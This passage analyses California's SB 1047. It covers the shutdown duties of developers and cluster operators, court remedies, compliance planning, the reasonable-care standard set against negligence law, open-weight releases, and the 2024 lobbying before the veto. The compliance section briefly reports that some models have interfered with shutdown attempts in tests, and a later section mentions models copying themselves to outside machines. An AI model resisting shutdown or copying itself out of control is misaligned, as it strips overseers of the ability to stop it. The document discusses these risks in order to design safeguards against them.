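Many developers train on rented machines, so the bill also required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability. Under the 16 April draft, they had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", a term the draft left undefined. The June rewrite removed the emergency condition and applied the duty to the machines that customers use. Under the final section 22604(a)(6), an operator had to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

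The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines joined by very fast networking, with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum, so the smallest cluster the bill covered could have trained a covered model in perhaps a month.

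The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. Covered models cost more than $100 million to train, so this presumably meant a customer renting computing on that scale, though the bill gave no period over which to measure it. The operator had to be able to shut down all the machines such a customer rented, including any running small, harmless models, which made the cluster rule cruder than the developer's rule. It was also less complete, because the operator did not have to write down when it would use the shutdown, and the clause about critical infrastructure applied only to developers.

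An operator that broke these rules would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. These are small sums for a company that rents out machines on this scale. Unlike a developer's penalty, an operator's would not have depended on harm.

The operator's power covered some copies that the developer could not shut down. The table shows who had to be able to stop a model, depending on where it was running.

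| Where the model is running | Developer | Cluster operator |
|---|---|---|
| A training run on a rented cluster | Yes | Yes |
| A public service in the developer's own data centre | Yes | No, because there is no customer |
| A customer's fine-tuned version, hosted by the developer | Yes, leaving aside the drafting oddity about cost | Only if the developer rents the machines on a large enough scale |
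| A copy hosted by a partner company | Only if the developer has kept control | Only if the partner rents computing on a large enough scale |
| Published weights on a small private server | No | No |
| Published weights on a very large rented cluster | No | Yes |
| Stolen weights | No | Only if the thief rents computing on a large enough scale |

Running a trained model takes far less computing than training it, so most people using published or stolen weights would have stayed below the threshold for the operator's duty. The duty would have been useful mainly against someone trying to train a dangerous model or run a large number of copies at once.

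### Court-ordered shutdowns and deletion

The spring drafts gave the state a way to force a shutdown through the courts. Under the 16 April draft, a judge could issue "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model". A judge could also order the deletion of the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described both remedies as subject to that condition.

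Shutdown and deletion are very different penalties. After a shutdown, the developer still has the weights and can restart the model, whereas deletion destroys an asset that cost at least $100 million to make. Deletion also achieves nothing once other people have copies, so it would have been useful mainly against a dangerous model that had never left the company.

The enrolled bill named neither shutdown nor deletion as a remedy. It let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" (a court order to do or stop something, or a formal ruling on the parties' rights) and any other relief the court considered appropriate. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown. The enrolled bill also no longer required harm for court orders, so the power was in one respect broader than before. Deletion would have been harder to obtain, because a company could have argued that the Legislature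 had considered that remedy and removed it.

The enrolled bill dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and, with it, another route to emergency action by the state. The April draft had instructed the division to issue guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. A committee was to advise the governor on when to proclaim an emergency. The enrolled bill left the governor's existing emergency powers unchanged but assigned nobody to work out beforehand how to use them against a malfunctioning model.

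### What compliance would have involved

The company in the previous section's example starts training in March 2026, lets its engineers use the model from August and opens it to customers in October. In March, shutting down is easy. Developers already save long training runs at intervals to protect against hardware faults, so staff can stop the run and later resume from the last saved copy. The delay costs money but destroys little work. AI companies voluntarily paused training runs in 2026.

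By October the model is running in many places, so the company first needs an inventory. It would list the public service, the versions the company's engineers use, testers' copies, customers' fine-tuned versions, and any copy on a partner's servers. Each entry needs an owner and a way to stop that copy. Saved copies that are not running could stay where they are, since the final definition concerned operation and no longer mentioned storage devices. An inventory of only the official product would miss the most worrying copies, such as an experimental version that an engineer set up in August with fewer restrictions.

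Someone must also have the authority to order a shutdown. A shutdown that has to wait for a chief executive who cannot be reached at night would be hard to call prompt. A sensible protocol would name a person on duty and a deputy, state what evidence they may act on, and protect them from blame for false alarms. The bill required senior staff to be responsible for compliance with the protocol, but it did not require the people who could order a shutdown to be independent of those responsible for sales.

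The shutdown method must also work without the model's cooperation. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A developer would therefore have wanted to put its controls in the servers, accounts and networks around the model, as the committee's June rewrite allowed, and to keep the model from accessing those controls. This gets harder as companies let AI systems manage more of their own computing.

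If a cloud company sells access to the model on its own platform, the developer may have no technical means of stopping those copies and must rely on a contract clause requiring the cloud company to do it. Whether the developer controls those copies arguably depends on whether it has kept such a clause. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability for a violation onto a customer, but it did not forbid a developer to hand over control of the copies. A cautious developer would have kept the right to have the copies stopped, set a time limit for the cloud company to respond, and tested whether the company's night staff knew about the requirement.

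The bill did not explicitly require rehearsals, but an auditor could hardly confirm a shutdown capability that nobody had ever tried. To avoid a full outage during drills, the company could halt its public service one region at a time, stop and resume a training run, and have staff walk through the remaining steps on paper. It could time each drill and replace the word "promptly" in its protocol with the measured times.

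Finally, the company needs a plan for customers who depend on the model. It would have to know which of them run critical infrastructure, warn them, and offer a substitute where it can. The substitute has to be a separately trained model, because a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model is likely to be a derivative, which a full shutdown would also stop. An older, weaker model would often be good enough.

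A shutdown plan also needs rules for restarting, which the bill did not include. The company would not have had to notify the state before restarting, although the ban on use while an unreasonable risk remained would still have applied. Much of this planning is ordinary practice for an online service that prepares for hacking and outages. The additional work is covering every copy at once and having staff who are willing to turn off a product that is working as customers expect.

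### The objections

In its letter to the committee, the Chamber wrote that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models", and that this would impede their ability to release models openly. The complaint was fair against the April draft. The committee's staff replied that the bill covered only models that developers "themselves control", and that the models people downloaded would "not contain an immutable kill switch". This was not yet quite accurate for the June text, in which the words about control did not apply to the covered model itself. It was accurate by August, when the text allowed a developer to publish its weights and comply by being able to stop its own copies.

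The Chamber also complained in the same sentence that developers could be liable for uses of their models that they could not control. The reply about kill switches did not address this. In the final bill, the obstacle to open release came from the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and from developers' responsibility for altered copies, which falls under the duty of reasonable care.

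Suddenly shutting down a model could also harm people who were in no danger from it, if hospitals, banks and power companies relied on it in their daily work. The final bill addressed this risk only in part. It limited critical infrastructure to assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California, so developers did not have to consider the effect on a hospital in Ohio, though they could.

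The infrastructure clause also fit poorly with the definition. A full shutdown meant stopping everything the developer controlled, while the clause required developers to consider the disruption from stopping "particular" derivatives. That wording suggests a developer could have left a copy running for a power company, but this would not have met the definition of a full shutdown. A better draft would have required developers to be able to stop everything and, separately, to stop individual copies. A sensible developer would have built both capabilities, because most problems affect one product or one customer.

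The Chamber-led coalition of trade associations also called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The shutdown duty in the final text was feasible, because a company that can start a model on its own servers can stop it there. The complaint of vagueness has more merit, because the bill did not specify whether "promptly" meant five minutes or two days. The protocol would have settled some of this, since outsiders had to be able to check its commitments, which would have pushed developers to set a time limit. But developers would have had a reason to choose a long one, and the state's non-binding guidance could have done little to stop them.

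The bill's failure to define "controlled" was more serious than its failure to set a time limit. Companies know how to argue over a time limit, and an auditor can compare one firm's figure with another's. But the shutdown duty applied to a copy on a partner's servers only if the developer controlled that copy, and the bill gave auditors no guidance for deciding this. The bill could have fixed this in one sentence by saying that a developer controls any copy that it can stop by technical means or has a contractual right to have stopped.

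The remaining objection is that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The copies most likely to cause a catastrophe may be ones that someone has stolen, ones that someone has downloaded and stripped of safeguards, or ones that a model has itself placed on an outside machine. Publishing the weights even made the duty easier to meet, because it did not cover downloaded copies.

No wording could have enabled a developer to shut down copies outside its control, and the April draft ran into problems by ignoring this limit. The shutdown duty still covered the period when a developer can do most about a dangerous model, from the first day of training until the weights leave its control. A company that found alarming behaviour during testing could have stopped before release. After a theft, it could have shut down its own service but not the stolen copy. For that case, the bill relied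 on a separate requirement to secure the model before training began, with protections suited to the risks, including those from well-resourced attackers.

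## The duty of reasonable care, and what it would have added to negligence law

SB 1047's shutdown duty would have covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled, but its duty of reasonable care would also have covered copies that other people held and altered. The phrase "reasonable care" comes from negligence law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Supporters argued that the bill asked for little that was new because every company already owed reasonable care. They were right that it would barely have changed how carefully a developer had to behave, but it would have changed when the state could act and what evidence it would have.

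### How negligence law works

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code sets the state's general rule. People are responsible for harm they do on purpose and for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves, according to the legislative staff summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a contractor digs a trench across a cycle path and leaves it without a barrier, and a cyclist rides into it after dark and breaks a wrist. The contractor owed passers-by a duty to take care and breached it by leaving the trench unguarded. The breach caused the fall, because a barrier would have stopped the cyclist, and the broken wrist is the damage. If the cyclist had braked in time, there would be no case, however careless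 the contractor had been.

Causation is harder to prove when the victim of someone's carelessness was harmed by a third person's crime. Courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but they are less likely to do so when the crime was foreseeable and the missing precaution was meant to prevent it. For example, a hotel that ignores broken locks may have to pay a guest whom an intruder attacks. Most of the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent involve a criminal, such as a terrorist who uses a model.

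To decide whether there was a breach, a court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is more useful to compare the cost with the expected harm that the precaution would avoid.

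Suppose a developer's staff estimate a 2 percent chance that someone will use the model they are about to release to cause a $2 billion disaster. More testing and better filters would cost $15 million, including the cost of delay, and cut the chance to 1 percent. This work would avoid 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million, in expected harm, so skipping it would be careless. If the initial chance were 0.6 percent and the same work halved it, the work would avoid only $6 million in expected harm, and skipping it would be reasonable.

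The answer changes at a starting risk of 1.5 percent. Two competent experts could easily disagree about whether the risk is above or below that figure, because there is no record of past AI disasters. The judge would ask the jury how a reasonably careful developer would have acted, and the jury would decide after hearing both sides' experts, without doing this arithmetic.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

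Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance", a phrase better known from auditing, that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. A company that runs every test the experts recommend and gets ambiguous results has acted with care, but it may be unable to give assurance, because that depends on how confident it can be about the model rather than on how it behaved.

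In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the older standard let the state sue for large penalties over the quality of a company's testing even when no harm had occurred. The company said its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under that policy still exposed many ambiguities. It argued that state officials who had never built a frontier model might be wrong about which precautions work.

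Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. Companies would have to write, publish and follow a safety protocol and describe it honestly, and the state would enforce little else before any harm occurred. If a weak protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had carried out the attack. Anthropic argued that courts would not blame a laptop's maker for a terrorist's plans because the maker has no realistic way to prevent them, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

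Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, when the committee approved the bill. He replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. He also gave Anthropic part of what it had asked for, as the table shows.

| Anthropic's request in July | The enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Before harm, act only on missing, ignored or misdescribed protocols and on imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only after harm or under an imminent risk, but court orders for any violation |
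| Count the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Adopted, and not limited to catastrophes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices for computing and model access | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Stop naming deletion of a model's weights as a remedy, and secure the weights instead | Deletion no longer named, with nothing in its place |
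| Remove customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

Calvin wrote that the Frontier Model Division's three most important jobs went to the existing Government Operations Agency: adjusting the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The audit rules, which had been only guidance under the Division, became binding. The Board of Frontier Models grew from five members to nine.

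Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now about halfway between the original and his company's version. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to judge compliance with a standard as open-ended as reasonable care.

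Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they would appease a few leading companies and do little for universities and open-source developers. He had a point about the standard, since the June text already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. But the new limit on penalties was a large concession, because under the August text a developer could write a poor protocol and pay no penalty unless somebody got hurt or was about to.

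### Where the duty appears in the final text

The enrolled bill spreads the duty of care over several clauses of section 22603 rather than imposing a general duty in a single sentence. Some of these clauses apply before training and some before use or release.

Section 22603(a)(3)(A) required the protocol to specify protections that would satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No other clause creates a duty in those words. The drafters may have meant the duty that negligence law already imposes, or the one in section 22603(a)(8), which required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. Under that catch-all clause, a developer that noticed a danger its protocol had missed could not defend itself by saying it had followed the protocol.

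Section 22603(b)(3) would have required developers to take reasonable care over safeguards before using or releasing a finished model. It was the clause most likely to decide a lawsuit, because by that stage the developer would have had test results and could have chosen to release the model, restrict it or wait.

Section 22603(b)(4) applied the same reasonable-care standard to tracing harm back to the model. For a hosted model, that might have meant keeping logs that tie each action to a customer's account. The clause also limited the duty "to the extent reasonably possible", which would have mattered for published weights, because a developer has no logs of what other people do with the model on their own machines.

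### How a court would have judged a developer's care

Under section 22606(b), a court would have considered four factors that were "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk. Wiener's announcement had mentioned consulting federal technical standards as another element of reasonable care, but the enrolled bill made considering such guidance a separate duty.

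The comparison with competitors resembles the way negligence law treats industry custom. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, decided a case about two tugs that had lost their tows in a storm and had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand held these owners responsible because a whole trade can be less careful than it should be. Under SB 1047, too, matching competitors would have counted in a developer's favor but would not have decided the case.

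Suppose two companies train equally powerful models. One publishes a protocol that requires its testers to try to fine-tune away the model's refusals before every release. The other tests only the finished model, and someone later removes that model's refusals and uses it to cause a disaster. The Attorney General could have shown the jury the first company's protocol as evidence that the test the second company skipped was known, affordable and in use. Since the bill also required companies to publish their protocols, each could have seen in advance how its precautions would compare with its rivals'.

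Comparing developers' protocols would have worked only if at least one company set a high standard. Only a handful of developers would have trained covered models, and if they had all weakened their protocols together, none would have looked careless by comparison. The Attorney General could still have argued, as Hand did, that the whole industry was careless, but would have had to prove it with expert witnesses instead of a competitor's protocol.

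### Penalties, court orders and damages

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking these safety duties. The bill capped the civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. The March draft had based the cap on the cost of developing the model, which excluded labour but included data and failed experiments.

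| Cost of training computation | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

Three violations could therefore have cost $70 million for a $100 million model and $700 million for a $1 billion model. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so a company that skipped a promised test and also failed to secure the same model might have committed one violation or two.

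The Attorney General could seek the penalty only if, on or after 1 January 2026, the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. A single injury caused by a violation would have been enough. On a literal reading, so would the theft of the developer's own weights after it had neglected its security, since weights are property. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a long reading of the August text, at one point summarises the condition as a violation that causes or materially enables critical harm, which is a much higher bar than the enrolled wording set.

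Even so, the penalties would have done little to change a company's calculations. Suppose a developer could spend $15 million to cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it doesn't, a 2 percent chance of a $10 million penalty costs it $200,000 on average. For a model with $1 billion of computing, the average penalty is $2 million. The expected damages are $40 million, or 2 percent of $2 billion. A developer that spends the money has taken reasonable care and should owe neither penalties nor damages.

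Damages deter a company only if it can pay them. A start-up with total assets of $500 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from skipping the work is $10 million, less than the $15 million it saves. If the law acts only after a disaster, carelessness is cheaper for such a company. The bill addressed one version of this problem in section 22606(c), which would have required courts to ignore the corporate structure and hold affiliates jointly liable if a developer had used subsidiaries to limit its liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated recovery.

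Under SB 1047, court orders would have been the remedy for carelessness that had not yet hurt anyone. Calvin reassured developers that the bar for these orders would be "high but reachable", because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He may have overstated how hard they would be to get. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that when a law expressly provides for injunctions and a government body will probably win its case, courts presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption, but it would have favored the Attorney General, so Anthropic had reason to call the power a possible "vector for overreach".

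The Attorney General could also have recovered damages, including punitive damages where a developer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The enrolled bill did not specify who would receive the money, but the March draft had provided for damages to "persons aggrieved".

Victims could not have sued under the bill, but they would have kept all their existing rights and might have used violations of the bill to support negligence claims. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. Showing that a developer had no shutdown capability or had not tested its model would have helped a victim much more than showing a breach of the bill's duty of care, which would have required proving carelessness anyway. The drafters had considered private lawsuits early on, when the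 March version required the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions for claims by injured people. That task was dropped when the Division was removed from the bill.

### Did the bill only restate existing law?

Many supporters argued that it did. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* points out that AI developers already have a duty to take reasonable care and are liable if they do not. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published a defence of the bill which concluded that it largely clarified what reasonable care means for frontier developers. The sponsors' own *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* claims only that the bill provided "more clarity than existing tort law". (Tort law is the wider body of rules on compensation for wrongs, and negligence is its largest part.)

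The general duty applies to AI companies even without an AI statute. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains the liability that companies may face when their models inflict large-scale harm or other people use them to inflict it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that tort liability is "ambient", meaning that it applies unless a law removes it, and that no law removes it for software. It also notes that attempts in the United States to make software developers generally liable by statute have mostly faltered. Supporters were therefore describing a duty that software companies had in principle but had seldom had to answer for.

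The reach of ordinary negligence law was also uncertain in the cases where SB 1047 mattered most. If a victim of a terrorist attack sued a developer, the developer would argue that it had no duty to control the terrorist and that the crime broke the chain of causation. Nobody could be sure whether these arguments would succeed until a court had ruled. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "materially enabled", so a developer sued by the Attorney General could not have relied on them. This is what Anthropic meant when it called the bill mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law".

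Negligence law also has a gap for purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income lost when a gas leak near Los Angeles emptied the neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. A cyberattack that shut down a bank network could cause enormous losses of this kind. SB 1047 counted $500 million of "damage" from such an attack as a critical harm and allowed the Attorney General to seek damages, without limiting either to physical losses. A court might still have applied the negligence limit to SB 1047, but the Attorney General could have argued that the bill's wording covered purely financial losses, an argument private plaintiffs lacked.

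Stating the duty clearly has some value even where it doesn't change the law. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, told the AI critic Gary Marcus that developers owe reasonable care "just like everyone else", but that tort law cannot deter companies that do not realise it applies to them. *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* draws a comparison with the Ford Pinto, whose maker knew its fuel tank was dangerous and sold the car anyway. A chief technology officer who had to sign a statement about reasonable care every year would probably know about the duty.

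The larger change was that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a company for taking a reckless risk, even if no one had been hurt. Negligence law allows a suit only after someone has been injured. The Attorney General also has investigators and a budget, while the families of people killed in an attack may not know that a model was involved and may have no way to find out.

They would also struggle to prove their case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) found safety practices at many frontier laboratories so opaque that outsiders would find it hard to establish liability after harm. It proposed documentation duties modelled on those in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. SB 1047 would have created much of this record: a dated protocol, test results with enough detail to replicate the tests, and an auditor's report.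 Under negligence law alone, a company decides what to document, and a cautious lawyer may advise it to keep fewer records.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan starts from the view that advance regulation of frontier AI is "anemic", which leaves tort law as the main check, and he does not think tort law is adequate. A summary in The ALI Adviser calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, and notes that society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks. Liability can punish that discovery, since a company that looks for a danger and finds one has created evidence against itself, while a company that never looked can plead ignorance. SB 1047 would have countered this incentive by requiring developers to look for dangers and record the search, and by making the rigour of the investigation one of the four factors in the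 developer's favour.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, instead criticised the bill for demanding too little. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), he called it an important first step but argued that frontier developers should be strictly liable, meaning that they should pay for the harm their models cause however careful they have been. The law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities, such as keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It?*).

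The earlier example shows what he wanted to change. When the risk was 0.6 percent, the developer could reasonably skip the $15 million precaution, and if the disaster then happened, its victims would get nothing from a negligence suit. Under strict liability the developer would still skip the precaution, because it cost more than it saved, but it would owe the victims $2 billion. It would also have to count that possible payment as a cost of releasing the model, and nobody would need to prove what a reasonable developer would have done. Strict liability has the same weakness as negligence when a company cannot pay, so it would not have replaced the power to act before harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what tort law could do both before and after regulation exists, which is more useful than treating tort law and regulation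 as alternatives.

### Published weights and other people's changes

SB 1047's cybersecurity and shutdown duties applied only to copies "controlled by the developer", but its main care clauses, sections 22603(a)(8) and (b)(3), had no such limit. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have had to take reasonable care that copies held by others would not cause or materially enable a critical harm.

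A developer could do nothing about copies of a model's weights once it had published them, so it would have had to take care beforehand. It would have had to ask what the model could do after someone removed its refusals. If the modified model gave little more help than a textbook, publication would have been easy to defend. If it gave serious help with a pathogen, filters on the developer's own website would have been irrelevant, and the developer would have had to remove the knowledge in a way that survives fine-tuning, delay publication, or not publish the weights.

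A developer also could not have avoided the duty by contract. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability for what users do, but section 22606(c) would have voided any contract term waiving or shifting liability for a violation in exchange for access to the developer's products.

The drafting oddity noted in the discussion of shutdown also affected the care duty. Section 22602(f)(3) counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the prices in the earlier example, where 2 × 10^26 operations cost $180 million, $10 million buys about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so only a fine-tune between those two sizes would have met both conditions. An $18 million fine-tune would have produced a derivative, for which the original developer was responsible, while a $36 million one would have produced a new covered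 model, for which the fine-tuner was responsible. A $500 fine-tune that removed the model's refusals would not have produced a derivative or a new covered model.

Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Wiener had promised to clarify how the bill treated models that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The August amendments set a $10 million floor, below which a fine-tuner had no obligations. Mowshowitz drew the natural inference that the original developer remained responsible for cheaper fine-tunes. The sponsors' summary defined a derivative as any copy or modified version, without mentioning cost. Lawyers at Covington & Burling, writing on Inside Global Tech, read the clause as requiring at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. The most likely explanation is that the drafters copied the cost condition from one definition into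 another, where it had the opposite effect.

The mistake would probably have mattered less to the care duty than it appears. Section 22603(b)(3) required safeguards against the *covered model* itself, as well as its derivatives, materially enabling a critical harm. If anyone can make a model dangerous for $500, a developer that publishes its weights has arguably let the original model enable whatever follows. A fine-tune that someone had plugged into a chat program was also "a copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software", which the definition covered however little the fine-tuning cost. And the protocol had to assess the risks of all post-training modifications, including small ones. Still, a company facing a penalty of up to $300 million would have litigated the point.

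### Public information and causation

Some exclusions protected developers, including open-weight developers. Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The reference to an ordinary person was added in August. Calvin explained the addition with the example of a model that draws together obscure virology papers to help someone build a bioweapon. The papers are public, but most people could not find and combine them, so a resulting disaster would have counted as critical harm.

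The other source could not be another covered model or a derivative of one, so a developer could not have excused its model by showing that a rival's equally large model gave the same instructions. A smaller model could have served as the other source. As smaller models improved, the exclusion would have covered more information, and a frontier developer might have escaped responsibility in 2027 for help that would have counted against it in 2025.

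The exclusion also covered only information that a model outputs, so it would not have protected the developer of a model that itself carried out a cyberattack, even if every technique the model used was in a public manual.

The bill also excluded harms unless the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had caused or materially enabled them. The sponsors expected judges to ask whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Suppose a criminal group downloads a published model, retrains it at great expense on its own data about power grids and uses it to cause a blackout. If the group could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch with the same effort, the developer would not be responsible. If the published model saved the group two years and $80 million, the developer probably did enable the attack, and the question would be whether it was careless to publish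 the model. Because the list included "storage," a company whose weak security let the group steal the weights could not have objected that it never released them.

### Would the duty have chilled research and release?

Opponents replied that even a duty that seems fair could deter people from useful work. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought the danger of rogue AI was significantly overstated. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, he called it overkill to apply such safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry. His example fits SB 1047 poorly, because few people would spend $100 million on computing for a poetry model, and reasonable care for a harmless model requires very little. The developer of such a model would, however, still have had to pay for a protocol and a yearly audit.

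Vagueness is a more serious problem. A jury judges a company's precautions after a disaster, when the warning signs look obvious, so a cautious company may spend more on them than the risk justifies, or not release the model. Anthropic added that firm rules written too early could lock the industry into poor practices. The August version reduced that second risk by letting each company design its own precautions, but this relied on the same open-ended standard that makes lawyers nervous.

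The chilling effect would have been strongest for companies that give their models away. Meta's policy manager told the Los Angeles Times that he worried particularly about open-source innovation, and the company had counted 20 million downloads of Llama 3 within about four months. The people who used those downloads got most of the benefit, but Meta would have faced the lawsuit after a disaster. A company in that position may withhold a model that the public would be better off having. Courts can consider an activity's public benefits when they decide whether a risk was reasonable, which should help an open-weight developer at trial, but the developer would still have to pay for its defense.

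Ordinary negligence law creates the same imbalance, and Meta published Llama anyway. Therefore, only the extra deterrent effect of a public enforcer, penalties and court orders counts against the bill. Nobody measured that effect. Anthropic, the only frontier developer to publish a detailed assessment of the final text, thought the burden was feasible for companies like itself. But Anthropic does not publish the weights of its frontier models, so its judgement is weaker evidence about companies that publish theirs.

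The feared order blocking a release would also have been hard to obtain in time. The Attorney General would have had the redacted protocol before training began, but the statement of compliance, with the test outcome, would not have been due until 30 days after first use or release. A company could have published the weights the day after it finished testing. Unless an employee had warned the state or the company had first used the model internally for some weeks, the Attorney General would have learned about an unreasonable release when no court order could reverse it.

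## The campaign over SB 1047 and the veto, summer and September 2024

In the summer of 2024, the debate over SB 1047 spread beyond the legislature. Technology companies, investors, scientists, actors and members of Congress wrote to Wiener or Newsom, and many cared less about particular clauses than about whether California should regulate AI models at all. According to Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Newsom had until 30 September to decide. He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

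### The opponents

Meta was the first of the big developers to object. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* quotes Google telling lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

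OpenAI did not come out against the bill until 21 August, six days after Wiener announced his main amendments. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on developing frontier systems safely but thought the federal government should do the regulating. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's role and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that the federal government should do such work.

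The most vocal opponents were investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, launched stopsb1047.com, a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter from more than 130 founders. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quoted the letter's claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which Wiener called "categorically false".

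The claim came from a clause, later removed, that made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the complaint more carefully, arguing that officers would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that had never happened, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, making the filings useless to readers. The August amendments removed the threat of prosecution, but a company could still have padded its statement this way.

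Some well-known scientists also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, called it "well-meaning" in *Fortune* on 6 August but predicted that it would harm innovation across the country, according to a summary on Public Now. Her main concern was the bill's effect on open-source development. CalChamber (2024) publicised a letter of opposition from researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also campaigned against the bill.

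Members of Congress joined the opposition in August, which was unusual for a state bill. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The Los Angeles Times reported that the group included Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, who, like Lofgren, represented parts of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

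### The supporters

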